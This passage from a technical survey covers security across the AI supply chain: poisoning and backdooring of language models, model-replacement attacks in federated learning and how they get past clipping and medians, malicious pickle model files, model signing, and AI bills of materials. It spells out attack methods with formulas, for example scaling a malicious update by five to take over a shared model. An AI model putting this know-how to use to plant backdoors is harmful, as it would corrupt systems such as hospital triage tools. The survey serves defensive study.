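With N = 250 and a filter that removes 99% of the poison, M = 250 / 0.01 = 25,000, so the filter multiplies the attacker's work by 100. That might stop a person writing pages by hand, but software can generate 25,000 pages quickly. The attacker must still get them collected.

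The formula also treats r as fixed, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. Poisoned documents made by the same method tend to pass or fail together, and an attacker who can test drafts on a similar filter will keep the ones that pass. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

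Percentage limits are misleading for a related reason. They give less protection as the dataset grows. A contract might, for example, allow no more than 0.001% of the training tokens to be malicious. For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, that limit allows 120,000 malicious tokens. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so this is about 71 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the same limit allows 2.6 million tokens, or roughly 1,550 documents, six times as many as the attack needed.

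A limit strict enough for the larger model would be almost impossible to audit by sampling. If all its training documents were 1,680 tokens long, there would be about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. A year later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reported that clean data can sometimes make a backdoor work.

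In the main experiment, researchers told a small open-weight model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 poisoned lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or none. A copy tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the comparison prompts that didn't. Without clean data, even 20 times as much poisoned data produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

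The effect does not depend on passing on a trait through numbers. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The classifier then classified 9.8% of patched images of other digits, which the attacker had never poisoned, as sevens. When the researchers added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.

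Their explanation is that clean data settles an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training mostly attaches German to the task, and the trait therefore stays hidden in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only remaining explanation. A simple statistical model expresses this as

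L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qK)).

Here L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, P is the number of poisoned examples, and K is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they involve the same task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to about 76%, close to the 72% in the experiment.

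Under the formula, dilution is also harmless if q is zero, because the extra data then changes nothing. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In their language experiments, they only tuned two small models, using poison they had made themselves, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in much larger models.

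Even so, the finding matters for anyone who tests each supplier's data separately. The hospital could tune a trial model on a neighbour's records alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding its own clean records. A heading that appears only on the neighbour's forms could serve as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising marks that show where records came from before mixing data, but they have not tested this.

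### What the guidance asks for

ETSI's report on data supply chains dates from August 2021, before any of these experiments. It found no legal, policy or standards framework specifically for the security of these supply chains. To illustrate the risk, it cited an experiment on a medical dataset for prescribing an anticoagulant, in which a fairly small number of malicious records greatly changed the dose for more than half of the patients. ETSI (2025) reissued the document as a technical report in January 2025, and its stated scope is still to review existing methods and identify gaps.

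The 2021 report is most precise about cryptography. A hash alone protects little if an intruder can replace both the data and the published hash, so ETSI recommends signing the hashes. Signing millions of hashes one by one would be slow, so ETSI suggests a hash tree. A program hashes each record, combines the hashes in groups, hashes each group, and repeats until one root hash remains for the owner to sign. If the groups are pairs, a user can verify one record among a million with about 20 further hashes.

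ETSI would extend this protection beyond the records, including to the methods used to clean the data, the training settings, the random seeds, and the model's initial and final parameters. Checking the complete chain means more or less repeating the training, which few organisations could afford for a large model. Checking only selected steps is cheaper, but ETSI warns that a strong attacker will probably get past it.

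The report's account of detecting poison by its content is outdated. It describes methods that remove outliers, on the grounds that poisoned data must lie outside the range of typical inputs to have much effect. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned number lists, however, had the same format as the clean ones and contained nothing visibly German.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from the NSA and its partners on 22 May 2025, and recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance describes both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks and adopts most of their defences. NSA asks curators to publish a hash for every item and periodically revisit the items' web addresses, and asks users to discard anything that fails the hash check. It also recommends trusted infrastructure, tightly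 controlled computing environments that isolate sensitive processing and prevent data from being changed while it is processed.

General web crawls are harder to protect because no trusted earlier version exists to compare them with. NSA suggests accepting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. It advises organisations that cannot examine such data properly to wait until some trust infrastructure is in place before using it.

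| Measure | Attacks it stops | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each item, checked at download | Split-view poisoning; changes in storage or transit | Items already malicious when the curator hashed them |
| Signature on the hashes | An intruder replacing data and hashes together | Poison signed by an authorised person |
| Provenance ledger | Secret changes to the record of sources and revisions | Poison from a source that nobody suspects |
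| Trusted infrastructure | Tampering with data or training on the developer's computers | Poison already in the data on arrival |
| Random or delayed snapshots | Most edits that moderators would soon undo | Edits that moderators accept |
| Agreement between many websites | A single planted page | An attacker who controls enough websites |
| Removal of outliers | Crude or unusual poison | Poison that resembles ordinary data |

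None of the first four measures can detect data that was already malicious when it was first recorded, such as the clerk's false records or a false medical page that a crawler collected. Developers can also sign model files, but a signature can't reveal whether the model was already malicious when they signed it. When organisations train a model jointly, a participant can poison the updates it sends without touching anyone else's data.

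Once staff know that one page was malicious, they can use provenance records to find everything else from that source and every model trained on it. Without these records, they might have to discard the whole dataset.

One item in the 2025 guidance now needs revision. NSA recommends adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, when there are few of them, so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that outnumbering made little difference in their experiments, and Clarke and colleagues showed that clean data of the same kind can make matters worse. ETSI's older advice to retrain regularly on trusted data has somewhat better support, since clean training after the poisoning weakened the German backdoor, although slowly and unevenly.

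A hospital that downloads a finished model depends on the developer for most of these measures. The NSA therefore advises users to ask for a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised data, and for evidence that the developer's filters work. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a developer could sign it honestly even if the training set contained 250 undiscovered poisoned documents. The NSA describes filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and says it cannot yet prescribe precise methods.

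## 2017 to 2026: training shared between organisations and data carried by telecom networks

The hospital's neighbours might refuse to hand over their patient records, because of the law or because they don't want another copy to exist. Federated learning lets several organisations train one model while each keeps its own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and presented it at a conference in 2017. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, but the same procedure works for hospitals. Training proceeds in rounds:

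1. A central server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model for a while on its own records.
3. Each participant sends back its update, the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and starts the next round.

The average gives each participant a weight in proportion to its number of records:

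w_new = w + Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

Here w is the current model, Δ_k is the update from participant k, n_k is the number of records that participant holds, and n is the total number of records across all participants. If the three hospitals hold 10,000, 10,000 and 5,000 records, their updates get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Averaging works because every participant starts each round from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two models trained from different random starting points, the result performed much worse than either.

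Participants keep their own records, but a model update can still reveal something about those records. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose update shows exactly which words a user has typed. They also acknowledge that participants still have to trust the server to some extent.

### One malicious hospital out of three

Suppose an intruder controls the training computer at the smallest hospital. The intruder has prepared a backdoored model, w*, which gives low priority to chest pain whenever a certain phrase appears. Sending the honest difference, w* − w, would move the shared model only a fifth of the way towards w*, because the hospital's weight is 0.2. So the intruder multiplies the difference by 5:

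w_new = w + 0.2 × 5 × (w* − w) + 0.4 × Δ_1 + 0.4 × Δ_2

Late in training, the other two hospitals send almost no change, so Δ_1 and Δ_2 are close to zero and the shared model becomes w*. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that, if the server applies the average in full, the scaling factor is the total number of records divided by the attacker's number of records, here 25,000 / 5,000 = 5.

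The server may also have to rely on the record count each hospital reports. If the smallest hospital claimed 20,000 records, its weight would rise to 0.5 and it would need to scale its update by a factor of only 2, which is less noticeable.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack as "model replacement". One attacker taking part in a single training round could make the shared model give the attacker's chosen answer on every backdoor input. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, compromising 8 was enough for the backdoor to work half the time, while an attacker who could only poison training data needed to compromise 400. Model replacement needed fewer because participants in federated learning control their training process as well as their data, and the frameworks of the time did not check that participants had trained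 correctly.

### Clipping and medians

The obvious defence is to limit the size of an update. In norm clipping, the server measures the length of each update, ‖Δ‖, and shrinks any that exceeds a limit M:

Δ_clipped = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

Another approach is to replace the average with a coordinate-wise median, where the server takes each of the model's parameters separately and uses the middle value of those submitted. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses this rule and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. (Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything.) With three hospitals, removing the highest and lowest values leaves only the median.

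An example with a single parameter shows what these rules do. The two larger hospitals send changes of 0.01 and 0.02. In one case, the smallest hospital is malicious and sends 5 in order to move the parameter by 1. In the other, it is an honest children's hospital whose patient data justify a change of 1.

| Rule | Change when the smallest hospital is malicious and sends 5 | Change when it is honest but unusual and sends 1 |
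|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1.012 | 0.212 |
| Clipping at 0.5, then weighted average | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both defences stop the attacker from setting the result, but they treat the children's hospital the same way they treat the attacker. Clipping halves the hospital's contribution, and taking the median removes it.

Clipping only slows the attack. Hospitals normally take part in every round, so the intruder can add another 0.1 each time and cover the full distance in ten rounds, unless the other hospitals' training pulls the model back. The median can be manipulated when the honest hospitals disagree. If the two honest hospitals send 0 and 1, the intruder can send any value in between and the server will adopt it.

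In experiments, clipping has worked well on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round had 30 participants, one of them an attacker. Most updates from honest participants had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, but a limit of 5 was too loose unless the server also added a little random noise. However, the attacker supplied only about a thirtieth of each round's data, while the smallest hospital supplies a fifth.

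In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping reduced a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% on an image task, but three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time on text from Reddit comments.

An attacker who knows the clipping limit can also train within it. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues did this in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) with backdoors for rare inputs, such as photographs of one airline's planes, which the model learned to label as trucks. Few honest participants have such examples, so their updates do little to correct the error. The attacks got past both clipping and Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. In a triage assistant, the equivalent would be a backdoor for a disease that only one of the hospitals treats.

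### When honest hospitals differ

Hospitals differ from one another more than most groups of participants do. *OptiGradTrust* (2025) attributes this in medical imaging to differences in patients, scanners and scanning protocols. A defence that looks for unusual updates will therefore flag many that come from honest hospitals.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how much accuracy attack-resistant methods such as the median lose when there is no attacker. Twenty participants trained a model to read handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. When every participant had a similar mixture of digits, taking the median of their updates gave 97.7% accuracy. When the mixtures differed, accuracy fell to 80.4%, while plain averaging stayed at 98.8%. Most of the loss was on the rarer digits, which the model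 had largely failed to learn.

They then designed an attack that needs no abnormal updates. Five of 25 participants copied the update of one honest participant, which gave that participant's data too much influence. When participants held differing data, accuracy dropped to 64.3% with the median as a defence, against 92.7% with plain averaging, so the defence reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

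Their remedy, bucketing, sorts the updates at random into small groups, averages each group, and then takes the median of those averages. The averages resemble each other more than the individual updates do, so the median discards less information from honest participants. However, one malicious update corrupts its group's average. That is tolerable with 25 participants, but three hospitals in groups of two make only two groups, and the attacker corrupts one of them.

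A related remedy, nearest neighbour mixing, first averages each update with those most similar to it. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), this can improve robustness when the malicious share of participants is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ describes the averaging rule in use. This limit is always less than one ninth, so the result covers a single attacker only in a group of at least ten.

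Plain averaging does not solve the problem either. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no linear combination of updates, including any weighted average, can tolerate even one Byzantine participant. Three hospitals are probably too few for any purely statistical defence, so they would do better to control access to the training computers and investigate any update that seems odd.

### Attacks and defences in 2026

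In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) showed that compromised participants can attack medians and similar rules without coordinating or exchanging messages. Many other attacks on these rules assume coordination. Each compromised participant works out its honest update, then shifts it in the opposite direction. It uses the shared model's changes over previous rounds to decide how far to shift, so that the result looks like normal variation. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the server uses. The attack aims to ruin the model's accuracy in general, not to plant a backdoor.

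The attack got past eight defences when a fifth of participants were compromised. On handwritten digits, it reduced accuracy under plain averaging by 81 percentage points, from 95%. Using the median limited the loss to 12 points, but one of the more elaborate filters lost as much as plain averaging. Participants had similar data in most of the tests, which should have helped the defences.

FLTrust, the most effective defence, reduced performance on the same task by about 7 points. Its server computes its own update from a small trusted dataset and gives less weight to any submitted update that points in a different direction. Mouri and colleagues object that a server in federated learning is not supposed to hold participants' data. The objection is stronger for millions of phones than for three hospitals, which could agree on a few hundred records that are either synthetic or used with patients'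 consent. Such a small dataset may still contain nothing relevant to a backdoor that targets a rare disease.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that research exaggerates these risks. Typical experiments assume that attackers make up 20% to 50% of participants and take part in every round. Chen and colleagues instead made only 1% to 10% of 100 participants malicious, selected 10 participants at random each round, and let data, computing power and connections vary between participants. Several backdoors that had seemed almost certain to work became unreliable, and one of them succeeded only at a setting that also severely reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which an operator would notice. But the rare-input backdoor remained effective on Texas100, a dataset of hospital stays.

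These results are more reassuring for an app on millions of phones than for the three hospitals. One compromised hospital is a third of the group, and nobody selects participants at random. However, each hospital has staff who monitor its systems, and Mouri and colleagues think a coordinated attack on several such organisations is unrealistic. An attacker could more plausibly compromise all three hospitals by tampering with an update to training software that they all install.

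Few developers have adopted the defences from research. Of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 listed no protection against poisoning, and most used plain averaging. Choosing a defence is also hard because researchers test on different datasets with different attacks and metrics, as Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. Standards have only begun to cover the subject, with an annex in *ISO/IEC 27090*, published in October 2026.

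### Hiding updates from the server

All the defences described so far, except plain clipping by the participants themselves, require the server to have access to individual updates. The hospitals may want to prevent this, because updates can leak patient data. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server access only to the sum of the updates.

In the usual design, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to submit 2, 3 and −1. A and B share 10, A and C share 4, and B and C share 7.

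- A sends 2 + 10 + 4 = 16.
- B sends 3 − 10 + 7 = 0.
- C sends −1 − 4 − 7 = −12.

The server adds 16, 0 and −12 and gets 4, the same as 2 + 3 − 1. A real system does this for every parameter, using arithmetic that wraps round at a large number so that each masked value looks completely random. Participants also give each other shares of their secrets, so that if one loses its connection, the others can remove the leftover masks.

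With only three hospitals, the protection is weak, because if A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract both from the sum and recover C's.

Secure aggregation also hides an attacker's update. A server that receives only the sum, 4, cannot determine whether the submissions were 2, 3 and −1 or 0, 0 and 4, and it cannot compute their median. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this makes model replacement easier, because the server cannot detect the abnormal update or trace it to whoever sent it. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) likewise describes secure aggregation as protecting only confidentiality.

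Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, remove part of the conflict. In *Armadillo*, a system by Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), each participant proves that its hidden update is no longer than an agreed limit, and the server leaves out any participant whose proof fails. The intruder at the smallest hospital could not multiply its update by 5 if the result exceeded the limit, but it could still send any false update within the limit, so the guarantee is roughly the same as with clipping.

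Armadillo completes each sum in three exchanges between the server and the participants, regardless of how many participants there are. An earlier system with the same guarantee needed 9 to 13 exchanges for a thousand participants. Ma and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn what it can. They chose settings for groups in which at most 5% of participants are corrupt, so a group in which one hospital in three is corrupt is far outside that range.

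Participants may also distrust the server, which could secretly drop one hospital's updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which the server publishes a proof that it compared the updates, excluded the inconsistent ones and weighted the rest by the stated rule.

Ideally, each hospital would prove that it had trained honestly from start to finish, but *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) explains that this still takes too much computation, because each training step turns into billions of arithmetic conditions to prove. Repeating a sample of the steps takes less computation, but the checker then sees the data used in them. Even a complete proof would establish only that the hospital ran the right computation on some set of records, so it would not detect the clerk's 200 false records from the earlier example.

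### Measurements from a mobile network

Some AI systems depend on a telecom network to produce their data as well as deliver it. For instance, the hospital might use an operator's estimates of how many phones are in each district to predict how busy its emergency department will be.

3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies that includes ETSI, writes the specifications for mobile networks. Its 5G design includes a network data analytics function, which collects measurements and returns statistics and predictions, such as the likely congestion in an area. The measurements come from other network components, the operator's management systems and outside applications. Some originate in phones, which report the strength of the signals they receive. Handset makers, equipment vendors, the operator and application companies can therefore all affect the estimate that reaches the hospital.

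3GPP's security specification for 5G has the components of the core network authenticate each other and encrypt their connections. A component requesting a service must also present a token showing that it has permission. More recent releases allow several analytics functions to train a model by federated learning, and these releases also control which functions may join. These measures are access controls in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. They exclude unauthorised participants, but a faulty base station or a tampered phone with valid credentials can still report false measurements.

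ITU-T Recommendation Y.3172, from 2019, presents an architecture for machine learning in networks as a chain of components: a data source, a collector, a preprocessor, the model, and then the parts that apply policy and deliver the output to where the network acts on it. The chain helps in deciding where to place checks. For example, an operator could compare reports from neighbouring base stations at the preprocessor, before any of them reach the model. How much disagreement is suspicious depends on the network and on how the data is used.

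### Data in transit, at rest and in process

ETSI has a technical committee for data, TC DATA, separate from its committee on securing AI. In *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, Mueck (2026), who chairs ETSI's board, groups TC DATA's work on distributed data into connectivity (data in transit), storage (data at rest) and compute (data in process). The committee is currently focused mainly on the EU Data Act, a law on access to data and its use, for which it is preparing shared data models and vocabularies. These should help the hospitals' systems use the same definition of a field called "urgency", though they won't show whether the value in the field is true.

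The two most common standards for data in transit are TLS, which protects a connection between two programs, and IPsec, which can protect all traffic between two sites. Both encrypt the data, detect changes to it and let the receiver verify who is at the other end. The telecom operator carrying records between the hospitals then cannot read the records or change them unnoticed, but it can still see when the hospitals communicate and roughly how much they send.

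TLS protects an update only while it travels to the server. If the intruder at the smallest hospital sends a backdoored update over TLS, the server receives it intact, confidential and correctly authenticated. Authentication does help afterwards, because the server can record which hospital sent each update and exclude a compromised hospital from later rounds.

Encrypting stored data protects the records on a stolen disk, but a program normally has to decrypt them before it can train on them. A trusted execution environment protects the data during training. It is an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates so that neither the operating system nor the company that owns the machine can read its contents. This approach is called confidential computing.

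Before sending anything, a hospital needs to know that the environment is genuine and runs the right program. Remote attestation works in four steps:

1. The hospital sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The processor hashes the program in the protected area and signs the hash and the number with a key that only genuine hardware should hold.
3. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the program it has approved.
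4. If both match, the hospital encrypts its update so that only this protected program can decrypt it.

A trusted execution environment offers another way to resolve the conflict over secure aggregation. The program inside it can inspect each update, apply clipping or a median, and release only the combined model, without the server's staff seeing any individual update. Of the 14 platforms Chen and colleagues compared, only Huawei's had trusted execution environments listed among its protections.

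The hospitals would then be trusting the chip maker, whose hardware has known weaknesses. Programs that share a processor can sometimes infer secrets from timing or from patterns of memory access. Someone with physical access can do more. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered attestation keys from Intel hardware, and anyone who holds such a key can forge a report that passes every step above. Intel and AMD don't design their products to protect against physical attacks of this kind, so the hospitals would still have to consider who can open the server cabinet.

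Attestation also covers only the program, not its input. If the smallest hospital had to train inside an attested environment, the intruder there could no longer multiply the update by 5, because the approved program wouldn't do that. But the intruder could still add false patient records before training began, and the hospital would then send a poisoned update with a valid attestation.

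## 2022 to 2026: model files, signatures and bills of materials

The hospital gets its base model from the model host as a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Files in some formats can run a program on the computer that loads them.

### Files that run code when loaded

For years developers mostly saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most only do harmless things, such as read a number or make a list, but one calls a Python function with arguments supplied by the file. Legitimate files need that instruction to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to run operating system commands as soon as someone loads the file.

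SafeTensors, a newer format, contains no instructions for the loader to execute. Each file starts with a header that gives the name, shape and position of every block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory.

A model also needs code that describes its layers and how they connect. This code comes with a library the hospital has already installed for common designs, but may come from the same repository as the weights for unusual ones. Transformers, a popular library, runs code from the repository only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Setting it brings back the risk that SafeTensors removed, which is that loading a downloaded model could run malicious code.

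Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats that major machine learning frameworks recommend. Their analysis covers all but the last of these:

| Format | Contents | Can a malicious file run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, loaded without restrictions | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, by design |
| Pickle, loaded by PyTorch with `weights_only=True` | The same, but the loader accepts only numbers and simple types | The loader is meant to prevent it |
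| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, plus weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras file in "safe mode" | A text description of the model, plus weights | The loader is meant to prevent it |
| ONNX | A graph built from a limited list of operations, plus weights | The limited list is meant to prevent it |
| SafeTensors | Numbers with names and shapes | No, unless the loader itself has a bug |

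Digregorio and colleagues then examined settings that developers advertise as secure and that still restore a complete model. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious file run any code the attacker chose. Some were in Keras's safe mode, whose files describe the model as data. They concluded that choosing a particular file format cannot guarantee safe loading. They also surveyed practitioners and found that names such as "safe mode" made people trust these settings more than they should.

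### What scans of model hosts found

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a scanner that runs each model in isolation. It records the system calls made while the model runs, such as those that open a file or a network connection, and compares them with 195 patterns of attack. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, the most widely used host, and the rest came from ModelScope and Kaggle.

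They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models they scanned there. Of these, 22 acted during loading, and the other 19 acted only when a program used the loaded model. By 19 August, the scanner had checked another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones.

Ali and Case describe two of the original 41 as real-world malware. One repository was presented as a language model that would need about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. Loading the file opened a connection that gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer. ModelShield detected it three days after upload, when it had 108 downloads.

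Most other scanners search a file for suspicious function names without running it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected 23 of the 41, and the best of the four that Ali and Case tested detected 38. This comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 are its own detections. As a check, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 in total, and manual inspection confirmed only 8 as malicious. ModelShield had missed 3 of those 8, so 41 is probably an undercount. ModelShield can also miss a payload that waits for a certain date or input.

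*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that a database run by the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Given the high rate of false alarms, some of those flags are probably wrong. The paper found that public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in 5,040 repositories. A reference doesn't always mean that a product depends on the model, since the model with the most references was one that Hugging Face provides for automated tests.

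Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. The recurring patterns they extracted included no code that verified where a model came from. Some developers passed the name of a flagged model and `trust_remote_code=True` in the same call. The analysis would have missed checks made elsewhere, for example in a deployment script, but it gives little reason to think many developers make them.

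The hospital's simplest precaution is to choose a model that its developer publishes in SafeTensors. If only a pickle file exists, staff can use an isolated computer to load it with restrictions, save the weights as SafeTensors and use the new file. This conversion removes code hidden in the file but does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

### Signing a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common signature format for models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with any type of model file and any size of model. Signing and checking take four steps:

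1. The developer's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which travels with the model.
4. Before loading the model, the hospital's program checks the signature, hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest.

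Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately, instead of signing the whole list once, would let someone combine genuine files that do not belong together, such as new weights and an old tokenizer.

Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign models without managing a long-lived key. Developers log in with an existing account, and the service issues a certificate that links the account to a signing key. It also records the signing in a public log. To demonstrate the process, Red Hat signed an IBM language model and then deleted its configuration file. Verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch".

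If someone changes a single byte of the hospital's copy, whether on the model host, in transit or on the hospital's own disk, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest and the check fails. If the attacker also changes the hash in the manifest to match, the signature check on the manifest fails instead.

The check must specify whose signature the hospital expects. An attacker can upload a malicious model under a name resembling the developer's and sign it with their own account. That signature is valid, so the hospital can detect the attack only by checking that the signer is the developer. The hospital therefore has to get the developer's signing identity from somewhere other than the download page.

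A backdoor trained into the model before signing passes every step, as does malicious code already in a pickle file. Banerjee and Aarne note in *AI Integrity* (2026) that poisoned training data can leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. The signature shows who is responsible for the files, but the hospital still has to decide whether to trust that publisher.

Developers have begun signing models. NVIDIA, for example, signs those in its catalogue with the OpenSSF format. However, operators who download such models to run them still have to set up the signature check by hand, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). A signature protects users only if it is checked, so software that loads models would ideally refuse an unsigned one unless the user overrides the refusal, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

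### Converted models and build provenance

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the file the developer signed. Quantisation rounds the model's weights to fewer bits, often about four instead of 16, so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. Somebody other than the developer usually makes and publishes the smaller copy. Its hashes differ from the original's, so the developer's signature does not cover it.

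Whoever converts a model can sign the converted copy, but the signature only identifies who converted it. To check that the conversion is faithful, someone has to repeat it from the original weights and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether this is possible. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and examined the 198 that contained a model file.

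None of the 198 recorded the full environment in which the conversion program was built and run, including the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. GGUF has no field for this, and only 19 model pages gave the program's version. These details can affect the output because some builds combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once instead of twice. The small difference can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the bytes in the file.

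Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they added the missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, the rounding recipe for each group of weights, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. So the main obstacle was missing information, which publishers could supply with little effort. A match would still show only that the conversion was faithful, and a faithful copy of a backdoored model has the backdoor too.

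Build provenance is a record of how a software file was produced. The main framework for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA provenance record identifies the system that built the file and gives the build instructions, the settings and the hashes of everything that went in. SLSA's build levels indicate how far the record can be trusted. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. At level 3, the service is also hardened so that people who run builds on it cannot forge the record.

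Such a record for the quantised copy could contain the hash of the original weights, the version and settings of the conversion program, and the hash of any calibration data. The record for the hospital's own tuning would list the base model, the training program, its settings and the three sets of patient records. A conversion is quick to repeat and check, but training a large model is not, so a training record is mostly a signed statement of the inputs.

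Every change to the weights requires new hashes and a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. Once the hospital tunes the model, it is the publisher of a new model and has to sign it, even if only its own staff ever check the signature.

### Bills of materials for AI

When someone discovers a flaw in a software component, users can search their software bills of materials to find out whether they use that component. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. According to the developer ralphbean in a GitHub discussion, the signature covers the model's integrity and authenticity, SLSA provenance describes how the model was built, and the bill of materials lists what it consists of. All three can use the same signed container format. The discussion also raises the question of whether the model's signature should include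 hashes of the other two records. Without such a link, a supplier could attach an accurate bill of materials to the wrong version of a model.

CycloneDX and SPDX are the dominant machine-readable formats for bills of materials, and both began with ordinary software. CycloneDX has component types for models and data, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3. In August 2025, Germany's federal cybersecurity office raised the minimum versions in its technical guideline to CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 (BSI, 2025), so an organisation that follows the guideline already has formats that can describe models and data.

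The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on 12 May listing the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials. The elements fall into seven clusters, covering the bill itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance. According to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*, the dataset entries include the data's origin, its sensitivity and the tools used to create or modify it.

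| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 | G7 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | `machine-learning-model` component | `AIPackage` | Model identifier, version and hash |
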